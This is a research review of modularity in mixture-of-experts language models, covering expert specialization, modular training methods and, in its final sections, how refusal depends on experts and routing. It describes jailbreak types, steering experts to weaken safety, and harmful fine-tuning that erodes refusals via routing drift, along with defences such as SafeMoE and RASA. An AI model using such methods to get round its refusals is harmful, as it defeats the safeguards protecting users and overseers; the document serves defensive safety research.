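*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) proposes that experts specialize in small tasks. An expert might close brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, without handling mathematics as a whole.

They began by comparing single neurons in experts with those in dense networks. For each of 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity of only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has something close to a dedicated neuron for that concept, but if detection needs dozens, the concept is spread across them. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds, and is 1 when both are perfect.

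Across 12 models, expert neurons did better than dense ones, and the gap was largest at k = 1. Size alone doesn't explain this, since OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Sparser models also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

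The comparison somewhat favours the experts. The team tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting before the classifier ran. This is a fair way to study what happens inside an expert, but it makes the network as a whole look more neatly organised than it is.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the passages where it added most to the residual stream and asked a language model to describe the expert's function in one sentence. A second language model used that description to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE completed chemical names, another processed patents and legal documents, and one in Qwen3 processed text about the administrative geography of Iran.

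To test whether the labels reflected the experts' effect on the output, the team wrote new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, that expert contributed the most to the word of the 64 experts in its layer, or was at least in the top eight. OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Better evidence for the labels is that the router didn't choose the expert in 80% of the cases written for other experts.

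These results suggest that experts are useful units for understanding a model's skills. But none of the roles described here is a value, and a willingness to deceive is much harder to locate in particular tokens than a task such as closing brackets.

### Several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts specialize, but argue that each one specializes in several unrelated areas. Text contains far more narrow topics and patterns, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must cover many. They give two reasons why an expert's micro-domains might have little in common. Topics that rarely appear together, such as cooking and programming, can share an expert without interfering much. Micro-batch balancing also forces the router to spread related tokens across experts.

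To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. The features were somewhat more related than chance would produce, but they were far from covering a single subject. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

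Routing also depended on many features together. In the same layer of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that used only one active feature per token predicted the router's choices with an F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.79 when it used 128. So even if a model has a clear feature for malice, that feature alone probably won't determine which experts process a token.

This seems to contradict the high scores that Herbst and colleagues reported. When Lasy and colleagues tested how well their rivals' labelling method predicted routing, it averaged only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own method, which describes many features for each expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60.

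Much of the difference comes from the tests. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a classifier that always answered "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the passages active, which lowers that score to 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also chose passages where the expert had its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues included ordinary uses as well. Both findings can be true, because an expert may have one job in which its effect is strongest and many others that a short label leaves out. Anyone who deletes an expert based on its label risks disrupting those other jobs.

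### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

Specialization may be clearer at a smaller scale. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons in six models, using text on medicine, mathematics and code as well as chat and Chinese text. They scored each neuron's importance to a subject as

I = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

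For each token, p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert and a is the neuron's activity. The length of w measures how strongly the neuron writes to the layer's output. A neuron therefore scores highly only if the router uses its expert and the neuron contributes a lot.

Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples on different subjects shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%.

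Neurons important to only one subject are concentrated in a minority of experts. For an average subject, 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of these neurons. Together they held 66% to 83% of them, and the router tended to select these experts more often for that subject. But the same experts also held neurons for other subjects. This explains how researchers can find subject preferences in routing without finding experts that belong to one subject.

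Zhou and colleagues also found that the form of the task mattered. Important neurons overlapped by 61% to 67% on average between samples in the same format, but by only 35% between multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers on the same material. Askin and colleagues likewise found that misalignment depended more on the task than on the subject, although they studied how harmful behaviour spreads rather than which neurons are important for ordinary tasks.

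Looking only at experts can also hide changes during training. Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, the median correlation was 0.99 for rankings of experts by importance and 0.94 for rankings of neurons. The small changes added up, so the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34.

After pretraining, neuron rankings changed most during fine-tuning on example answers and hardly at all during later stages such as preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. Values may still change in those later stages. A rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned, so a large change in behaviour may leave the ranking of important neurons almost intact.

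Removing neurons works better than removing whole experts in some cases and worse in others. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons in GLM-4.7-Flash's routed experts, the model averaged 71.9 on 11 tests, compared with 69.0 for a version with a quarter of its experts removed. With half removed from Qwen3, removing whole experts worked better, scoring 60.8 compared with 52.7 for the better of their two neuron-removal methods. Both approaches were meant to preserve general ability, so these results don't show how well either would isolate one trait.

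### Poor choices on hard tokens

Even if a model had an expert suited to a difficult case, the router might not choose it. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using mathematics problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B had solved correctly. At each token of a solution, they replaced the router's choice in the last layer with each of 32 alternative sets of eight experts, drawn from the 32 experts the router had scored highest. For each set, they recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution. They called a token "confident" if this probability averaged above 90% across the alternatives and "fragile" if it averaged 50% or below.

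| Tokens | Share of tokens | How often the router's choice was best | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, where the choice of experts mattered most, the router's preferences carried little information. Its choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, less than the 3% expected by chance, and ranked in the top ten 37% of the time, slightly more than chance. The gap of 20.4 percentage points exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the results. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

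The training method helps explain this. The model runs only the experts the router selects, so the language-modelling loss doesn't measure whether another set would have done better. Load balancing doesn't provide this information either, because it depends only on how much work each expert gets. When Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to favor better sets of experts, two models became slightly more likely to solve competition problems. The models therefore already contained some useful computation that their routers weren't selecting.

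The study covered mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check. A developer who wanted a router to send ethically difficult requests to a carefully trained expert would face the same gap in training and would probably have less reliable feedback about which choice was right.

### Experts as units of control

Experts are a reasonable place to start inspecting a model because there are far fewer of them than neurons, and their labels can suggest where a skill is located. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and checking them with ablations and unusual inputs.

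Training or removing an expert is riskier. Training one expert on examples of honesty may also alter its other functions, and the router may not use it when honesty is difficult. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that studies linking experts to languages, coding and even refusals show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. Removing an expert could therefore harm other abilities while leaving part of the behaviour elsewhere in the model.

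So experts in ordinary models don't meet the standard for modules, at least for values. Developers could try to change that by adding separation to the training objective. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that tasks stayed spread across experts under ordinary training, with or without load balancing. When the researchers added a loss that rewarded routing by task, each task went mainly to one expert, and accuracy stayed about the same.

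## Training a network to form separate modules

Ordinary training doesn't reward a mixture-of-experts model for handling different kinds of work in separate experts. Several research groups have added such a reward to the loss or built the separation into the architecture. These methods need a criterion for what belongs in the same module, and the groups have tried text labels, document boundaries, and gradients.

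### Experts assigned by label

The simplest approach is to decide in advance which expert handles which text. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) sorted about 74 billion words of training text into eight domains by source, including court opinions, medical papers, product reviews and Reddit comments. They replaced every feed-forward layer of a transformer with eight experts, one per domain. During training, every token in a document went to the expert for that document's domain, so the model needed no learned router. Training on a court opinion therefore never updated the medical expert, though it still updated the attention layers and embeddings, which all eight domains shared.

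The team trained DEMix and dense models for 48 hours on the same number of chips and compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. DEMix was clearly better at the smallest size, averaging 18.4 to the dense model's 20.6. At the largest size both averaged 13.8, although the DEMix model had 7 billion parameters in total and the dense one had 1.3 billion. DEMix did worse on Reddit, news and general web text, probably because these sources are varied and overlap with other domains, so sharing parameters helps a model predict them.

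To soften the boundaries, Gururangan and colleagues let several experts contribute at once when the model was in use. They set each expert's weight with Bayes' rule:

p(domain j | text so far) ∝ p(text so far | domain j) × p(domain j)

An expert gets more weight if it has predicted the earlier text well. Mixing the experts lowered the largest model's perplexity to 13.4. A dense model that read a domain label at the start of each text also reached 13.4, so separate experts made no difference to prediction at this size.

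Separate experts made the model easier to edit. Removing the legal expert from the smallest model raised perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9, close to the 22.7 of a model trained without any court opinions. Across the eight domains, removing the matching expert raised average perplexity from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for models that had never trained on the domain. Copying the closest expert and training only the copy could also add a new domain while leaving the original model intact.

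Gururangan and colleagues conclude that most learning about a domain probably happens in its expert, but they warn that removing the expert doesn't guarantee the model forgets the domain, because the shared parts also learned from its text. They suggest removing experts to deal with hate speech and extremism. However, their tests removed the experts for whole sources and measured how well the model predicted text from those sources, so the results are evidence about knowledge and style rather than values.

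Labels can also train an ordinary router. The task-routing loss in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* penalizes the router when it gives low weight to the expert that developers have chosen for a task:

L_router = −(1/N) Σ log p(x, eₓ)

N is the number of tokens in the batch, eₓ is the chosen expert for token x, and p(x, eₓ) is the weight the router gives that expert. A weight of 0.5 produces a penalty of 0.69, and a weight of 0.9 produces one of 0.11. Developers add a fraction of this penalty to the usual language-modelling loss.

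The paper proves that such a division of labour is possible. The proof treats a task as a set of sentence templates, such as "_ is in _", and a table of facts to fill them, such as Paris and France. A single-layer mixture of experts can then give each task its own expert. One attention head identifies the template and another identifies the subject, and the router chooses the expert using only the template. The size of each expert depends on its own task's templates and facts, not on how many other tasks the model has to learn. The proof doesn't show that training will find this arrangement.

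With the task-routing loss, training came close to forming separate modules in a one-layer model that learned 50 types of fact from an online knowledge base. With more experts, accuracy was often slightly higher with the loss than without it. But the tests covered only the recall of facts, and the method needs a task label for every token. The wording of "Paris is in France" shows which task it belongs to, but wording may not be enough to label an answer as honest or misleading, because both can have the same form.

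### Grouping tokens by document

Domain labels can be hard to obtain, and they fix the boundaries before anyone knows which ones suit the model. In EMO, Wang and colleagues rely instead on the fact that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. For each document, the router averages its weights over all T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = top d experts by (1/T) Σ pₜ

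The layer then selects experts for every token in the document only from this pool, and rescales the weights of the experts in the pool so that they add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has six experts, a pool holds three, and each token uses two. The router's average weights for the experts over a recipe are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, so the recipe's pool contains the first three. If the router scores expert 5 highest for the token "200", the token must still use two of the first three. Expert 5 doesn't run on any of the recipe's tokens, so it receives no gradient from the recipe. An ordinary mixture of experts would have sent "200" to expert 5 whether it appeared in a recipe or a tax form.

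The size of the pool, d, determines how strict the separation is. If d equals the number of experts each token uses, every token in a document uses the same experts. If d equals the total number of routed experts, EMO becomes an ordinary mixture of experts. Wang and colleagues draw d at random for each document. In a smaller training run with d fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU when it used 32 experts but only 33.6 when it used all of them. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0 and 38.1, respectively.

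Balancing the load within a micro-batch conflicts with the document rule and made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues balanced it across many more documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of them shared, and uses eight experts per token. The team trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage. They also trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data.

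| Test | Standard mixture of experts | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower in four of the five rows. It also scored lower in the same four rows when the team trained both designs on only 130 billion tokens. EMO's design therefore probably reduces capability slightly.

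The benefit appears when developers keep only some of the experts. To build a smaller model for mathematics, for example, they run a few mathematics questions through EMO, rank the experts in each layer by the average weight the router gives them, and delete all but the highest-ranked. One question with worked examples was enough to choose a good subset. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average across subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, while the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points.

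The groups of experts also became easier to interpret. The team clustered tokens by the experts that processed them and had a language model describe each cluster. EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, while the standard model's matched parts of speech such as prepositions. EMO's subsets did poorly on a miscellaneous category of MMLU questions, as one would expect if each group of experts covers a limited range of subjects.

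Developers may be able to add some of this structure late in training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its first trillion tokens and applied the document rule only in the final stage. Cutting that model to 32 experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for EMO. In another test, they fine-tuned a 32-expert subset of EMO by itself and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the subset had alone.

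These results show that a small group of experts can be enough to handle a subject. To remove an ability, developers would also need to know that the remaining experts don't have it, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. Performance fell quickly towards chance when they kept random subsets of experts, so knowledge of a subject isn't spread evenly across them. But even if one group of 16 experts is enough for biology, another 16 might also handle much of it.

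The team suggests that future work could let developers switch off experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge. These controls would apply to particular subjects. Emergent misalignment spreads easily across subjects, so EMO's boundaries probably wouldn't contain it, especially since the attention layers and the shared expert process every document.

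Min gives the general argument behind this work in *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Min argues that mixtures of experts aren't functionally modular, even though they look modular, because developers can't take the experts relevant to one subject and use them alone. The problem grows as models get larger and sparser, since people without a lot of hardware can't run or fine-tune the whole model. The standard model's large losses in the EMO experiments support Min's view.

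Min's proposed solution is called ModMoE. It uses no human labels, produces experts that specialize in meaning instead of vocabulary, and works with subsets of different sizes, with or without fine-tuning. EMO, which Min co-developed, has the same properties, so ModMoE is probably the same method under another name, although Min doesn't equate the two in the talk's abstract or in the EMO paper.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

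Two documents on the same subject can push a model's parameters in opposite directions, and two on different subjects can push them in the same direction. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, therefore train the router to group examples that call for similar changes. They divide each batch into small groups of examples from the same task and calculate a gradient gₘ for each group m. The router earns the reward

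R = Σₖ ‖Σₘ pₘₖgₘ‖² / (dₖ + ε)

Here pₘₖ is the share of group m that the router assigns to expert k, dₖ is the total share assigned to that expert, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients that point the same way add up to a long vector and produce a high reward, while opposing gradients cancel. Dividing by dₖ keeps an expert's reward from increasing just because it processes more examples.

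Li and colleagues give an example with three gradients of length one and two experts. The dot product of gradients 1 and 2 is 0.9, and gradient 3 has a dot product of 0.2 with each of them. If gradients 1 and 2 share an expert, their sum has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, which gives a score of 3.8 / 2 = 1.9. Gradient 3 scores 1 alone, for a total of 2.9. Either of the other pairings gives a total of 2.2. None of the gradients conflict, so a method that only separates conflicting examples would not favor the better grouping.

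The researchers tested this on five mixtures of text-classification tasks, using eight small LoRA experts added to frozen language models. They measured each expert's purity, the share of its gradient that came from its main task.

| Routing method | Accuracy | Purity | Variation in load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 75.9% | 0.437 | 0.031 |
| A load-balancing loss (the Switch version) | 75.7% | 0.442 | 0.008 |
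| Gradient-based reward | 77.0% | 0.565 | 0.015 |

The load-balancing loss made experts share the work more evenly but barely changed purity, which is why Li and colleagues distinguish balanced use from specialization. Their method raised accuracy by about 1.1 points but slowed each training step by 4% in one test and 12% in another. Even with their method, more than 40% of an average expert's gradient came from tasks other than its main one.

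In principle, grouping by gradient suits values better than grouping by subject. If bad medical advice and bad financial advice change a model in similar ways, the router might send both to the same expert without anyone labelling them as bad. This is plausible because Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights chosen with one kind of bad advice often reduced the spread from another kind. But Li and colleagues tested only classifying English text. They also didn't report removing an expert to see what the model lost, so their main evidence of separation is purity, which describes the training signal rather than the resulting behaviour.

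### Separating a dense network

Developers can also encourage separation in a network that has no experts or router. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021), which treated neurons as points in a graph, tested two methods, starting training from weights that already formed groups and adding a loss term that favoured groups. Both made small networks easier to divide, with little reduction in accuracy.

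Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They found that the clusters in pretrained models are highly "enmeshed", meaning that neurons in different clusters interact heavily. This is compatible with Filan and colleagues' finding that trained networks are often easier to divide than untrained ones, since a network can be easier to divide and still be far from separable.

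Golechha and colleagues added a "clusterability loss" to training, which penalizes interactions between clusters. The clusters then learned different and smaller circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. A person who wants to understand one computation therefore has less of the network to examine.

If two clusters didn't interact, changing one could not alter the other's activity, which would also address the problem of shared parameters in a mixture of experts. But the loss doesn't determine what each cluster does. The work concerns how a network divides up ordinary tasks such as recognizing images, so it doesn't show whether a harmful disposition would be confined to one cluster or appear in all of them.

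### Experts small enough to read

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts have several unrelated jobs partly because a layer handles far more topics than it has experts. An obvious response is to use many more experts, each of them smaller.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, shrink each expert to the smallest possible size. Their design, the Semantic Trajectory MoE, has 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers, and each expert computes

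E(h) = w_up × SiLU(w_down · h)

The expert measures the residual stream h along a single direction, w_down, applies a simple function called SiLU to the result, and writes the output along another single direction, w_up. Researchers can find the words an expert promotes by multiplying w_up by the matrix that turns the model's final representation into word scores. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes the names of European capitals.

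The router is also easier to inspect than most routers. It places each token and each expert in a 64-dimensional space and chooses the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. The word "bank" after "muddy river" shared about 14% of its initial experts with "bank" after "central", so the choice depends on context as well as the word.

When Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for each of their 8,192 experts, only about 15% of the experts clearly fitted one category, and about 65% mixed several. They nonetheless call the experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning. An expert that writes along only one direction can still promote unrelated words.

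Still, some of the labels predicted what the experts do. Blocking an expert labelled for time reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking one labelled for places reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect. Neither did blocking one labelled for numbers, because the router rarely used it on the test prompts. The researchers could also steer the model by moving tokens closer to an expert in the router's space. Across 44 prompts, steering towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%.

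Steering towards two experts at once worked only when they were in different layers. Steering towards the time and place experts, which are both in layer 4, raised the probability of their words by 567% and 44% when done separately, but by only 41% and 35% when done together. When Ternovtsii and Bilak combined the time expert with a number expert in layer 7, the increases were 513% and 18%, close to the 567% and 19% from steering towards each separately. They attribute the interference to the steering method, because moving a token towards one expert changes its distance from every other expert in that layer. The result therefore limits how developers can combine adjustments, but it isn't evidence that the experts' functions overlap.

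These results come from models with only 76 to 84 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. A version with an ordinary linear router had a slightly better perplexity, 32.8 compared with 33.9, and researchers could steer it too, although they had to run test prompts to find the right experts. Steering affected military and legal words much less, raising them by about 20%, and Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that safety-relevant content may be spread over more experts. Even these tests measured vocabulary, and a model that talks more about war hasn't necessarily become more violent.

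Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, use far more experts, 262,144 in every layer, in models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so they assemble each one from two parts. In the simpler version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half i can combine with any second half j:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

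Pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves gives 262,144 experts, and the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. But sharing halves makes individual experts harder to control. Developers can block one combination, but they can't retrain or delete its weights without affecting many others, because each half belongs to 512 experts.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models of similar total size trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The better of Monet's two versions averaged 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the dense models across eight tests. Many of its experts specialized in recognizable topics, such as chemical compounds or US states. One responded to "Bay" as a place and another to the "Bay" in "Bayesian".

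Monet also made knowledge easier to remove. The team assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other, then deleted all the experts for one subject at a time. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the MMLU chemistry score by 5.5 points, while deleting the law experts lowered the law score by only 0.8. Scores in other subjects mostly changed little. The chemistry drop is substantial because a Monet model of this size averages about 35% on MMLU, and guessing would give 25%.

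Switching off neurons to remove subjects from a dense model of the same size did more damage to unrelated subjects. In OLMoE, an ordinary mixture of experts, no expert met the researchers' standard for belonging to a subject. Programming languages separated more cleanly than subjects did. In a Monet model trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, and the average for five other languages by 1.1.

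Park and colleagues then tested a behaviour, the production of toxic text. They measured how strongly the use of each expert correlated with the toxicity of the text, and removed the experts with the strongest correlations. The table gives the results on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

| Share of experts removed | Probability of toxic output | Average score on eight ability tests |
|---|---|---|
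| None | 92.6% | 47.8 |
| 1.0% | 90.9% | 47.9 |
| 4.1% | 76.8% | 47.8 |
| 14.4% | 56.4% | 46.7 |

Removing 4.1% of the experts made toxic output noticeably less common without measurably reducing ability, but even after the largest removal the model still produced toxic output more than half the time. On a second test, with prompts about minority groups, removing 15% of the experts lowered the average hate score from 0.64 to 0.43 and reduced ability by 2.3 points.

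The toxicity result is better evidence for controlling behaviour than a fall in a chemistry score, but toxicity is an unusually easy case. Toxic text contains recognizable words, so the experts that promote those words are easy to find by correlation. That method may not work for dangerous medical advice, which can use the same vocabulary as good advice. The toxicity also came from pretraining on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether Monet would confine a disposition learned later from a narrow set of harmful examples.

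## Where refusal sits in a mixture-of-experts model

Refusing harmful requests is the best-studied value-laden behaviour in mixture-of-experts models. It is harder to trace than toxic language because the model has to recognize that a request is harmful, often without any telltale words, and then decline it. If a few experts handled refusal, developers could inspect, protect or retrain them. But refusal could also depend on the router, which has to send harmful requests to those experts.

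### Finding experts linked to a behaviour

The usual method compares how often the router chooses each expert on two sets of text that differ in one behaviour. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, call their version SteerMoE. To find experts linked to safety, they gave the model each harmful question twice, once followed by a stock refusal and once by an answer that people had labelled unsafe. They then calculated a score for every expert from the tokens of the answers:

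Δ = A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂

N₁ is the number of tokens in the refusals, and A₁ is how many of them the router sent to the expert. N₂ and A₂ are the same counts for the unsafe answers. If an expert processed 300 of 1,000 tokens in the refusals and 120 of 1,000 in the unsafe answers, its score would be 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, which links it to refusal. A score near zero means the expert is about equally active in refusals and unsafe answers.

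SteerMoE adjusts the router's scores while the model is running, without changing any weights, so that the model uses some of the linked experts more and others less. Fayyaz and colleagues also applied it to faithfulness, meaning whether a model bases its answer on a document it is given. For this, they compared expert activity on the same question with and without the document.

Across 11 benchmarks and six models, steering raised safety by up to 20 percentage points and faithfulness by up to 27. On a test that used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, Qwen3-30B-A3B's safe answers rose only from 7% to 27%. When documents contradicted each other, the same model acknowledged the conflict 45% of the time, up from 28%. Ordinary reading comprehension barely changed, and every model still answered all 100 harmless requests in a test of unnecessary refusals. Steering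 in the opposite direction can make a model less safe.

Steering these experts changes the model's behaviour, so they play a causal role in it. But the comparison was between short, formulaic refusals and varied unsafe answers, so some of the experts may be linked to apologetic wording rather than to safety. The benefit may also be small against other attacks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SteerMoE on two models and three types of jailbreak in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, and the share of harmless answers rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

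### Recognizing harm and declining to help

The experts that recognize a harmful request may be different from the ones that produce the refusal. *SAFEx* (2025) separates these two groups by comparing plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions. Experts active on both seem to recognize harmful content, while those active only on the plain requests seem to control the refusal. A model could therefore detect the harm in a jailbreak and still comply.

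Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured how much of a whole layer's influence on refusal a single expert's output could reproduce. In three models, the average was 78% when they could pick the expert from any layer, and 54% when it had to come from the layer where the whole-layer effect was strongest. Single experts can carry much of the refusal signal, but the signal isn't concentrated in one place.

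Some of the refusal behavior lies outside the experts. Experts at the fixed location accounted for 76% of the effect, but 46% when the model had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) asking it to behave safely. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the attention layers handle refusals prompted by such instructions, while the experts handle refusals learned in training. They didn't test the attention layers separately.

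Routing was also a poor guide to which experts influenced refusal. Experts that the router favoured on harmful prompts affected refusal more than randomly chosen experts did in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. Even in gpt-oss-20b, counting only the router's first choice makes routing look more specialized than it is, because the first of the four active experts gets only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

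*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a small course project, likewise found that harmful and benign prompts share most of Mixtral's experts. Its routing analysis used only ten prompts of each kind, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### How fine-tuning changes the route

A model can lose its refusals if fine-tuning changes which experts process harmful requests. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning significantly alters routing, so a model learns a new task partly by sending tokens to different experts. According to *Router Prior Bias* (2026), some widely used training tools omit load balancing or router training after pretraining.

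Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call the change on harmful requests safety routing drift. They measure it in each layer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

drift = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight that the original, safety-trained model's router gives expert i on a harmful request, and qᵢ is the weight after fine-tuning. If the weights don't change, the drift is zero. If a layer had two experts and their weights went from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the drift would be about 0.18.

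In three models, drift increased during fine-tuning and was strongly correlated with the share of unsafe answers. This happened even when the training data were harmless, though harmful data made both much worse. The correlation alone is weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers, since any two things that grow during training will be correlated.

Kim and colleagues therefore developed SafeMoE, which interrupts fine-tuning at intervals to reduce the drift on 100 harmful requests. These interruptions add about 2% to training time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from five of the eight models they tested. They trained OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and the others on 500 harmful examples alone.

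| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The models learned the summarizing task about as well with SafeMoE as without it. SafeMoE's weakest result was on OLMoE fine-tuned to write database queries, where unsafe answers fell from 64% to 17%. When fine-tuning could change every parameter in OLMoE, including its experts, SafeMoE cut unsafe answers from 58% to 2%.

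Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to safety in these models. This is plausible, but part of SafeMoE's benefit may come from preserving how the model represents harmful requests. The router's choices depend on the residual stream, so penalizing routing drift also discourages changes to earlier layers that would alter that representation.

### Retraining the experts

SafeMoE protects refusals a model already has. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests it currently answers is a different problem. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training often teaches the model to send dangerous prompts to experts that already refuse, without correcting the experts that help produce harmful answers. A new jailbreak may still reach those uncorrected experts.

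To test this, they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks, which made 99% to 100% of its answers harmless. They then forced the fine-tuned model to process the prompts with the experts that the original model had used. Harmless answers fell to between 54% and 61%, depending on the type of jailbreak, compared with between 10% and 47% for the original model. Some of the gain therefore came from changes other than routing, but much of it depended on the new routes. The test may exaggerate the importance of those routes, since forcing old routes on a model whose other parts have changed could disrupt it in other ways.

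Their alternative, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn:

1. It pairs each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that the model answers, and discards pairs that don't fit this pattern.
2. It finds the experts that are more active on the jailbreak versions than on the plain ones. Liang and colleagues call these "safety-critical experts".
3. It freezes the router and all other experts, and trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreak versions. Another language model writes varied refusals so that the experts don't just memorize one phrase.
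4. It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreak versions more like the plain requests, by reducing the divergence between their average routing weights.

The whole cycle runs three times. When Liang and colleagues restored the original routing in a model trained this way, 94% to 96% of its answers were still harmless.

They also tried leaving out or changing parts of the method. The table gives results for OLMoE. The first number in each pair comes from training against jailbreaks that scramble the text, and the second comes from training against jailbreaks that hide the request in a story. Harmlessness is the percentage of harmless answers to the type of jailbreak used in training. Over-refusal is the percentage of acceptable requests that the model refused.

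| What training changed | Harmlessness | Over-refusal | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 / 10 | 17 | 62 |
| Selected experts and router, alternating (RASA) | 100 / 100 | 12 / 12 | 66 / 64 |
| Selected experts only | 100 / 90 | 24 / 14 | 63 / 72 |
| Router only | 18 / 8 | 17 / 10 | 59 / 63 |
| Selected experts and router, at the same time | 94 / 92 | 23 / 20 | 62 / 64 |
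| All parameters | 99 / 100 | 72 / 100 | 19 / 1 |
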